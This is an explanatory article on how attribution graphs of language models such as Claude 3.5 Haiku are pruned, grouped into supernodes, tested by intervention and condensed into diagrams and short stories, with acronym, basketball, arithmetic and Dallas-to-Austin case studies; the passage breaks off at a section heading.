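# Grouping and Summarising Attribution Graphs: What the Short Stories Leave Out

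## How a traced computation becomes a diagram and a short story

An attribution graph maps the computation that led a language model to one output on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often match a concept a person would recognise, such as "Texas". Its links show how strongly one node directly affects another. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in its present form in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure and evaluates it, mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe in human terms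 what happens inside a neural network.

Even for a short prompt the full graph can have millions of links. What most readers see instead is a small drawing of labelled boxes and arrows, and what they remember is often a single sentence, such as "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin". Something drops out at each step between the computation and the sentence, and an omission at one step has different causes, and different remedies, from an omission at another. Six stages of loss are worth naming separately:

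- Replacement: a more readable stand-in takes over part of the model's computation. It reproduces that part imperfectly, and only its active features get nodes in the graph.
- Frozen attention: the analyst holds fixed the part of the model that determines which earlier words feed into which later ones.
- Pruning: a program removes the nodes and links with little computed influence on the output.
- Grouping: the analyst merges features into labelled sets, called supernodes.
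- Drawing: the analyst chooses which supernodes and arrows go into the published diagram.
- Telling: a writer follows one route through the diagram and puts it into words.

### The stand-in

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position with banks of artificial neurons. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream, which is the input to all later layers. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The standard conjecture is that a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

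Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs, and the units of this second network are the features. A feature at layer ℓ takes its input from the residual stream at that layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output there and at every later layer. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),

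where JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The imitated MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′ over all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ. Training penalises the distance between the true outputs and the imitated ones, and it also penalises feature activity as such, which is why so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

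Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. These labels can be wrong even when the subject matter is simple. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. They noticed the mistake only because, in arithmetic, they could plot the feature's activity over every possible problem.

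The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs. On its own, the best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original. Errors at one layer feed into the next and grow, so the researchers build a more exact version for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. It uses the attention patterns and scaling factors that the original model computed on that prompt, and at every layer and position it adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output. These corrections guarantee that the two models' outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that both reach the output in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches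 a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction) and diverged further in later layers.

The differences added back become error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own and cannot be interpreted. On some prompts they dominate. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request. In a joint review of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes block the tracing of important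 circuits in many cases.

Replacement can also simplify a computation without leaving an error node. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:", a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder folded this chain into features at the first layer, which makes the graph less repetitive. But the layer-by-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that alternately reinforced one another, and the cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works that way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents the mechanism even before anyone groups features or draws a diagram.

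The nodes an analyst has to group depend on the choice of stand-in, even for the same prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons can serve as a basis as sparse as one kind of learned feature, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use features that describe a whole turn of a conversation, so their graph has nodes per turn rather than per token.

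### Drawing the links

The graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the active features at each position, for the errors and for the most probable output tokens. With attention patterns and scaling factors held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and the weight of the link from a source s to a target t is

link(s→t) = a_s × w_(s→t).

Here a_s is the activation of the source on this prompt, and w_(s→t) is the summed weight of every linear route from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention layers, that does not pass through another feature. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the target contributes 2. The total input to a feature, before its threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming links. A negative link means that the source reduces the target's input.

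This arithmetic leaves out why attention went where it did. In one example, the prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and breaks off in the next sentence just after the word "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The attribution graph links "Sally" features to the output "Sally" but doesn't explain those links, although the interesting part is surely that attention went to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. The same problem occurs with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central, and say that they found many other prompts on which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless. Newer tools have begun to address this.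 Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features and graphs, now offers graphs that also trace attention. But freezing attention remains common practice. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) do so in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, and list the inclusion of attention as future work.

Only active features have nodes, so if one part of the model completely suppresses a feature, neither the feature nor the suppression appears in the graph. This omission also matters for any claim about competition inside the model. Ameisen and colleagues encountered the problem when studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about famous and invented people. Features for "can't answer" are inactive when the name is known, so the researchers could find them only by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name.

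Each graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues liken it to an execution trace, the record of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds in general.

### Influence, and what the sign has to do with it

Few of the nodes in a full graph matter much, and a node's direct links are a poor guide to which ones do, since a feature may affect the output only through others. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute an influence score that takes in indirect routes. They replace every link weight with its absolute value (or, in a variant, set the negative weights to zero), and then divide the links into each node by their sum, so that a node's inputs add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of A is the share of the target's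 input that comes directly from the source. An entry of A² adds up all the two-step routes between them, where the strength of a route is the product of the shares along it, and A³ does the same for routes of three steps. The influence matrix is the total:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The short form holds because multiplying (I − A) by (I + A + A² + …) makes every term cancel except I. Nor is there any worry about the sum running on for ever: links only go forward through the layers, so no route can be longer than the graph is deep. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output token's row of B, averaged over the candidate output tokens by their probabilities if there are several.

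When the first step of this recipe uses absolute values, it discards the signs of the weights. Suppose a feature receives +6 from one source and −2 from another. The two sources get shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and A does not record that the smaller one worked against the feature. If the weights were +5 and −5, they would cancel and leave the feature unchanged, yet each source would count for half of its input. The variant that sets negative weights to zero gives the opposing source no share at all, which makes it a candidate for removal. In both versions, high influence means that a node plays a large part in the sums. To find out whether it pushed towards the output or away from it, the analyst has to check the signed links.

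The score measures importance reasonably well. On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn in the original model and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the size of the actual change was 0.72. They used the absolute value of the change because influence has no sign, so the check supports the ranking of nodes but doesn't test the direction of their effects.

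### Pruning and the two scores

The pruning program ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining link by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's own influence, and keeps the highest-scoring links that together account for 98% of the total. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of links about five-hundredfold. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say that they set them by hand to keep the graphs manageable without losing the important paths. The graphs published with the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku went through another round of pruning, in which Lindsey and colleagues tagged nodes of interest to keep them in, so human judgement of what is interesting affected these graphs before the grouping began.

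Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The completeness score takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, then averages these shares, giving more weight to more influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that runs entirely through features. After pruning, the discarded nodes also count as errors.

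An invented graph with a single feature shows how the replacement and completeness scores differ. The output gets 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from a prompt token and half from another error node. The replacement score is the fraction of influence that can be traced from the token to the output, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The output has weight 1 and a share of 0.8, and the feature has weight 0.8 and a share of 0.5, so the score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit for each explained step, while the replacement score falls whenever an error node supplies input along the chain.

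The gap between the two scores is just as wide in practice. On a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph from layer-by-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Layer-by-layer transcoders tend to give longer paths, which have more places for error nodes to enter. On another prompt, an analogy about capitals, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, against 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. Anyone who quotes one of these scores for a graph should say which it is. Draye and colleagues report about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement with their own transcoders for two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, when they allow relatively many features to be active.

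Ameisen and colleagues published how much is lost at four pruning settings for one prompt. The prompt is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", and the model completes the acronym with "SG".

| Share of influence the nodes must cover | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Each successive cut lowers completeness more per node removed. Removing 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers it by 0.04. Removing the next 82 lowers it by 0.13, and removing the 28 after that lowers it by 0.12, roughly ten times as much per node as the first cut. At the default setting, three tenths of the input to the nodes that matter already comes from errors or discarded nodes, even by the more lenient of the two scores. These figures are for a single prompt, but they fit the general estimate by Ameisen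 and colleagues that a tenfold cut in nodes lowers completeness by about 20%.

### Why anyone groups features at all

Fifty-five nodes are still too many for a readable diagram, and many of them do much the same job. Draye and colleagues say this is partly because similar features appear at several layers. A more fundamental reason for grouping is that single features are often narrower than the concept an analyst wants to talk about.

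Ameisen and colleagues tested this with the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders tended to have narrower features. This is a small test of one word, but it shows that an ordinary concept can lack a single feature of its own. The test doesn't settle whether the original model lacks a general "during" unit or whether the transcoder has split one up while learning to be sparse, a known fault of such methods called feature splitting. A related fault can leave a general feature inactive on some cases it should cover, because narrower features have taken them over. For instance, a feature for American cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles.

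An analyst who refused to group would therefore get a list of fragments that differed from prompt to prompt, and would miss what the fragments have in common. That list would not be a more faithful account of how the model came to output "during". This is the best argument for supernodes, and a good one. The drawback is that the analyst now chooses the level of description. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by hand is laborious, somewhat subjective and likely to lose information. They also say it makes it hard to study whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another, since different members of a group may be active on each.

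Their rules for grouping features are loose. Depending on which aspect matters for the claim they want to make, they group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output, or have similar incoming and outgoing links. They generally want a group's members to promote one another and to push the nodes after them in the same direction. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

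Once the groups exist, a formula supplies the arrows between them. For a target group N_t and a source group N_s, the strength of the arrow is

Σ_t [ frac_external(t) × Σ_s A′(t,s) ] / Σ_t frac_external(t),

where t runs over the members of the target group, s runs over the members of the source group, A′(t,s) is the link between two individual nodes, and frac_external(t) is the fraction of t's input that comes from outside its own group. In words, the formula adds up what each target feature receives from the source group and then takes an average over the target features, in which those fed mainly by their own group-mates count for less. An average can of course hide a great deal. If the source group feeds one of five target features strongly and the other four not at all, the arrow can be as thick as if it fed all five moderately.

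Anyone can follow this procedure with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source version that handles models of up to 14 billion parameters. The user computes the graph, prunes it to a chosen threshold, pins the nodes that seem important, groups those that seem to do similar work, and labels each group. The formulas are the same for every user, but the pins, groups and labels depend on who is using the tool. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs that people had generated on Neuronpedia.

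### Testing the groups

The graph describes the local replacement model, so testing a claim about the original model requires an intervention. The analyst changes the activity of chosen features in the original model and measures the effects. Usually, the analyst changes a whole supernode at once by multiplying the activity of its features by a negative number. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust a group until the experiment gave the result they wanted.

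Some confirmed predictions are only weak evidence, however. As long as attention stays frozen, a feature's effect on the next one along a direct link follows almost automatically from how the graph was computed. Suppose the graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a word. If someone suppresses A, a drop in B is almost guaranteed, so the stronger test is whether C and the word also respond. Ameisen and colleagues also tried each intervention over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They describe the resulting validation as very coarse. Lindsey and colleagues treat the change in the model's actual output as the most important evidence because these complications don't affect it.

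### The diagram, the story and the missing score

The analyst selects some of the groups for the summary diagram. Lindsey and colleagues call the results "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not compute the two scores for the diagram, with everything left out of it counted as error, because their published subgraphs often omit parts that are "boring" but necessary. On an addition problem, for example, many features represent only that the prompt is about mathematics, and others raise the probability of any number at all. These features are necessary for the answer, but they do not help to explain why the model answers 95 and not 94. The researchers also did not measure how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge this.

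The reason is partly sound, because a low score would not by itself count against a diagram. The score falls by the same amount whether the missing influence belongs to "this is a maths problem" or to a second route to the answer that the diagram should have included. But without a score, or some account of the omitted nodes, a reader cannot tell from the diagram whether the analyst left out background context or a rival explanation. Ameisen and colleagues call for more principled ways to separate the two, and suggest comparing families of similar prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them. Grouped graphs can be scored in the meantime. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines both scores for such graphs and counts only the features inside a group as explained.

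The prose story is shorter still, and each sentence tends to follow only one of the branches a diagram can show. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways at work on almost every prompt they investigated, some cooperating and some competing. The stories also come from a favourable sample. They estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes. They published an interactive version of the graph next to each diagram, so a patient reader can recover what the story and diagram left out, and most of what the grouping left out. Recovering what was lost through pruning, frozen attention or replacement would require running the analysis again, because the interactive version doesn't include it.

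## Deciding which features belong together: "Digital", Michael Jordan and 36+59

A pruned attribution graph still has dozens or hundreds of nodes, and there is no fixed method for grouping them. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours to analyse a single prompt by hand. Ameisen and colleagues choose among three criteria for grouping (similar contexts, similar effects on the output or similar links) according to the claim they are making about the mechanism. An analyst therefore needs at least a rough hypothesis before grouping, and another analyst with a different question could reasonably group the same nodes differently.

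The researchers also want members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. The shared direction matters because an arrow in a diagram represents a push in one direction. If one member raises a later node and another lowers it by the same amount, no single arrow describes both effects.

The grounds for grouping features can conflict with what an analyst wants from the group. *ADAG* (2026), which presents an automatic method for forming supernodes, reports that features with similar inputs often have opposing effects on the output. Grouping such features by input produces a supernode with no consistent effect, while grouping them by effect separates features that respond to the same thing. *ADAG* adds that it is unclear in advance what properties a good supernode has, because all earlier grouping was manual.

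Even a single feature can push a model towards both the right answer and a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that its "4 + 5" features pushed it towards the incorrect output "9" but also activated features that use 9 as an intermediate step towards 27. Whether such a feature has the same sign as its neighbours therefore depends on which later node the analyst considers.

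### Three features for one letter

Some groupings are hard to dispute. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG" with 99% probability. Three features active on "Digital" respond to that word in different cases and contexts. Those differences might matter on another prompt, but here only the word's first letter matters. All three features also have positive links to the same later nodes, so the researchers treat them as one unit called "Digital".

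The link weights in the interactive graph that Ameisen and colleagues published support this. The three features have links of +0.098, +0.045 and +0.017 to a feature that promotes acronyms containing "DA". All three weights are positive, but the largest is almost six times the smallest. Another feature, for "digital" in compound nouns, is not in the group, even though its link to the same target is +0.016, nearly as strong as the third member's. So even this simple group has a slightly arbitrary border. Including the extra feature would have raised the group's total from 0.160 to 0.176 without changing the story.

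The resulting diagram has three main routes. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features for their own initial in the right position, and these lead to a group for "DAG". Each word's group also links directly to the output. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where attention goes, which their method holds fixed.

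### Pushing a whole group negative

The researchers intervene on a group using a method they call constrained patching, and its details determine how strong the evidence from a successful result is. They first run the model normally, recording the output of every MLP layer and the attention patterns. Then they choose a range of layers and replace each MLP's output in that range with the recorded output plus an edit for the chosen features. With a factor of −1, which they used for the acronym, a feature with activation 4 is treated as having activation −4, so the edit subtracts twice the feature's original contribution. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs compute normally again, but the attention patterns stay as recorded throughout.

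Inside the range, a change at one layer cannot spread to the MLPs of the next. Ameisen and colleagues block the spread because a cross-layer feature contributes to many layers. If an edit at layer 2 could alter layer 3 while they were also editing layer 3, they might count the same effect twice. They also describe recomputing the features inside the range, which lets changes spread but often leads to cascading errors.

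Blocking the spread has the drawback of guaranteeing some results by construction. In the acronym graph, the "Digital" features are at layer 1, one of the features for a "D" in the right position is at layer 11, and a feature for "DAG" is at layer 16. If the range ends at layer 11, the direct effect on the "D" feature is guaranteed to match the link in the graph, so the test is what happens at layer 16 and at the output. According to Lindsey and colleagues, such a test can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph overwhelm a predicted direct effect, or because a predicted indirect effect doesn't exist in the original model. If the range instead ended at layer 16, the "DAG" feature would receive only the direct effect of "Digital", and a drop in its activity would not be evidence for the chain between them.

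Another limit is that attention is frozen in both the graph and the intervention. If "National" affects the output by influencing attention, neither will show it, so a successful test does not justify leaving the word out of the diagram.

Within these limits, the acronym result is striking. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "Group" supernode, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%. The most likely output became "ADA" at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN". The diagram predicts that the model would lose the "G" and keep the "DA", but not that it would add an "A" at the front, since the diagram's "D" features promote "D" as the first letter.

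The sizes of such effects are harder to interpret than their directions. Each published figure is the largest effect from several layer ranges, and the researchers also chose the intervention strength by trial and error. Setting features to zero often did not change the model's answer, which they attribute to interventions capturing only part of each mechanism. Effect size also depends on the number of features in a group. The group for "A" in second place has one feature, and the group for "D" in first place has six. Suppressing the single "A" feature had only a minor effect on the output at a factor of −1, but a clear effect at −5. A weak result can therefore mean that a group is small or that its effect is indirect, even when the step it represents is important.

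For "Analytics", the researchers tested each feature in the group separately, at a factor of −10. The graph suggested that these features act mostly through later acronym features, from layer 13 onwards, so an edit that extended past those layers should have lost much of its effect, and it did. Most experiments instead suppress the whole group and check only the direction of the change.

### Eleven features in one box

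The 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with 65% probability. The diagram shows two parallel paths to this answer. One starts from "plays" and "sport" and runs through a group called "say a sport", which promotes basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from the group "Michael Jordan and celebrities" and runs through "basketball discussion", which promotes "basketball" and suppresses "football".

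The Michael Jordan group contains different kinds of features. Eleven of its members link directly to one feature for discussions of basketball, and the researchers' labels for those eleven fall into four kinds.

| Kind of feature | Members | Summed link to the basketball feature |
|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" as a full name | 2 | +0.071 |
| "Jordan" as a surname or word | 3 | +0.104 |
| Famous people called Michael | 2 | +0.066 |
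| Jordan together with something unrelated | 4 | +0.062 |

Each feature in the last row combines Jordan with another meaning: rhythm and relaxing, the old west, democracy in Chinese text, or conditioner. The conditioner feature is active on "Jordan" or "conditioner", especially after "air". Ameisen and colleagues say they include features with several meanings as long as one is relevant to the prompt. One feature they included is more active on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

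You can't tell this from the group's label, but the group holds up well by the researchers' criteria. All eleven links to the basketball feature are positive, and they add up to 0.303. That is more than the feature's largest single input, a link of 0.201 from an earlier feature of the same kind. Removing the four odd members would give the group a clearer meaning, but it would discard a fifth of the group's effect on the basketball feature and so give a less accurate account of where the push towards basketball comes from.

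The group's boundary is harder to justify. It leaves out a feature for famous athletes and coaches, even though that feature's link to the same basketball feature (+0.020) is stronger than those of four members. The omission is odd because the group is named after Michael Jordan and celebrities.

The box also contains a process. The members in the table come from layers 1 to 4. One of the features at layer 1 already identifies the two words "Michael Jordan" as a pair, and others respond to each name separately. Ameisen and colleagues say that a complex set of mechanisms seems to supply the model's information about Jordan at this point, and that they put the features involved into one supernode. This grouping loses little for the claim that Jordan's name leads to basketball, but it hides how the model gets from a first name and a surname to a particular person.

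The other two boxes match what the researchers wanted less well. In "basketball discussion", the feature from the table's last column receives a link of +0.201 from one other member and negative links totalling −0.049 from three others. Its direct link to the output "basketball" is also slightly negative, at −0.012, although the group as a whole promotes that word. Its link to "football" is more negative, at −0.045, so the feature may still favour basketball over its rivals, because only the gaps between candidate words affect their probabilities. The "say a sport" group contains a feature that the researchers labelled "don't say a popular sport". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model do the grouping under stricter written rules. Features that promote a word, features for the concept behind it and features that suppress it go into separate groups, and weakly related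 features stay ungrouped.

The diagram's main claim, that there are two paths, still stands. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group, the output changed a great deal, but the other group changed comparatively little. If one group had acted mainly through the other, suppressing the first should have weakened the second as well. Suppressing "basketball discussion" also had a large effect on the output, which supports its place as an intermediate step. Because the claim and the results both concern whole groups, the results would probably hold if a few features were moved in or out of the boxes.

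### Two routes through 36 + 59

Researchers can check a feature's label far more thoroughly in arithmetic than with names and sports. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems of the form a + b, with both numbers from 0 to 99, to find out what each feature contributes. They plotted each feature's activity on the "=" token on a square grid, with a on one axis and b on the other. Features that depend on only one of the numbers produce horizontal or vertical stripes. Features for the sum produce diagonal lines, because the sum is constant along a diagonal. Lookup table features, as the researchers call them, are active only when each number meets its own condition, such as one ending in 6 and the other in 9. They produce scattered points or patches.

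In the diagram, the model works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel. On the first route, features for the digits 6 and 9 activate a "6 plus 9" lookup feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the second, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The routes then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Ameisen and colleagues count three main routes because they separate a moderately precise estimate of size from a rougher one. Lindsey and colleagues describe only two in their account of the same case.

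The interventions support separating last digit from size. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number reduced activity throughout the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number did the reverse. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the sum and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for the 9 in 59 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and the evidence for two routes is better than the evidence for exactly what each one computes.

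#### A wrong label that passes the test

The researchers' first label for the "6 plus 9" feature was "sum ends in 5", as told earlier. This may sound like a quibble, since 6 plus 9 does end in 5. But the two labels belong to different steps, and Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the model needs both. Before its threshold applies, a feature that takes its input directly from the two numbers receives one contribution from each, plus a constant:

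h(a, b) = p(a) + q(b) + c.

Whatever p and q are, it follows that

h(6, 9) + h(7, 8) = h(6, 8) + h(7, 9),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose now that the feature is active on 6 + 9 and on 7 + 8, as a feature for sums ending in 5 should be. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be above it too. But 6 + 8 is 14 and 7 + 9 is 16, and neither ends in 5. No feature can detect sums ending in 5 in a single step from the digits. The model first needs features for particular pairs of digits, which then feed a feature for the sum.

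An analyst who kept the wrong label could reasonably have put the "6 plus 9" feature in the same box as the real "sum ends in 5" features. The diagram would then have shown digits leading to the last digit of the sum in one step, which the equation rules out.

The mistake was easy to make from ordinary text, where researchers usually look for a feature's meaning. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 plus 9" feature active in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. One citation is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. In examples like this, a reader can see that a number ending in 5 comes next but has no reason to think of 6 and 9. The two possible meanings are easy to tell apart on the grid. A feature for sums ending in 5 would be active on 1,000 of the 10,000 problems, in diagonal lines,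 while a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 would be active on 100, or 200 if either number can come first.

An intervention would probably not have caught the error, because testing what a group of features does to the output can confirm that the group matters even when its label is wrong. In the *Polymer* citation, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses its addition features to work out the year, and the test is demanding because most of the effect runs through later features rather than directly to the output. But an analyst who believed that the labels were "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 8" would have predicted the same change.

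Ameisen and colleagues report numerous errors of this kind in arithmetic alone. They had trouble telling apart features that estimate size at different scales, and could not always tell whether a feature was limited to certain numbers or only seemed so because those numbers were common in their example texts. They expect the problem to be worse outside arithmetic, where there is no grid of all possible inputs. They suspect that boxes with names like "unknown entity" or "harmful request" merge features that have specialised roles at different depths of the model.

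### Features that look alike

Some direct evidence now supports this suspicion. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that are active when a model names the colour of grass. Both respond to texts about green, promote words for green, and lie in similar middle layers. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature feeds later features for colour codes in web design, and suppressing it did change the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

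These features belong in one box by the first two grounds for grouping, contexts and output words. A test of that box would very likely have succeeded, because one of the features is enough to change the answer. The diagram would then have shown the other feature playing a role it does not have.

The three researchers then collected ten sets of three to five lookalike features. In each set, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, and scored the rank of the right one from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5. Given the texts that most activate each feature, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446, but also adding the later features that each candidate typically feeds improved it to 0.355. The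 researchers chose these sets because their members were hard to tell apart, so the result is little evidence of how many members of an ordinary supernode are idle. It does suggest that similar links are a safer basis for grouping than similar contexts, and that grouping by labels alone is risky.

Grouping features leaves so much room for judgement that it matters that Lindsey and colleagues settled their groups before measuring any effects. Their prediction could have failed, which makes a successful intervention considerably more convincing. But this safeguard doesn't cover the choice of layer range, and a different grouping, settled just as early, might have passed the same test.

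## Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku: the two-step story and the direct path

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", with 98% probability. The model could do this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving the capital of Texas. Or it might have learned to output "Austin" when "capital" and "Dallas" occur together, perhaps from a similar sentence in its training data, without representing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues, who use this prompt as the introductory example in their study, conclude that the model does both, performing "genuine two-step reasoning internally, which coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning".

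The short version, "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin", leaves out the direct path from Dallas to Austin. How much that matters depends on how strong the direct path is and what someone uses the story to claim.

### Six groups

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features that matter into six supernodes. "Capital", "state" and "Dallas" correspond to words in the prompt. The others are "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

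The members are more varied than these names suggest. Four of the "capital" features respond most strongly to the word "capital" itself, but another is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The "Texas" features respond to different subjects connected with the state, including its law and government, which have no obvious bearing on the question. One "say a capital" feature promotes the names of US state capitals. Another's top output words look unrelated, but it is in the group because it is often active just before the name of a national capital. One "say Austin" feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, and the researchers put it in that group because "Austin" is the word it promotes most.

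In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from "state", while "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly raise the probability of "Austin". Even the two-step route needs both branches, because "Texas" alone would support "Houston" equally well. The short version leaves out the "capital" branch, but this does little harm because anyone who knows the question can fill it in.

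### Switching the groups off

The researchers suppressed one group at a time, at a factor of −2, and measured the output and the other groups' activity as a percentage of normal.

| Group suppressed | Effect on later groups | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall to 0%, "say a capital" to 88% | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| "Texas" | "say Austin" falls to 21% | No word above 11%; Austin 6% |
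| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fall to 5% or less | Texas 66% |
| "say a capital" | "say Austin" falls to 18% | Texas 76% |
| "state" | Partial drops, none below 41% | Austin 91% |

The two-step route predicts most of these results. Without "Dallas" the model still names a state capital but lacks the information to pick the right one. Without "capital" it answers "Texas", as if the question had been which state contains Dallas. That answer shows that the model has the state's name available while it processes this prompt. Without the "state" group the answer hardly changes, which supports leaving that group out of the short version.

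The "Texas" result fits the two-step story less well. The probability spread thinly over words such as "located" and "not", even though "say a capital" stayed at about its normal level. When the researchers suppressed "Dallas", the model gave another state's capital. In the "Texas" test, the "Dallas" features were still active, and the effects of the "Texas" features were reversed, whereas suppressing "Dallas" only left the "Texas" features inactive. We can't tell from the two-step story which of these differences matters.

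### Replacing Texas with somewhere else

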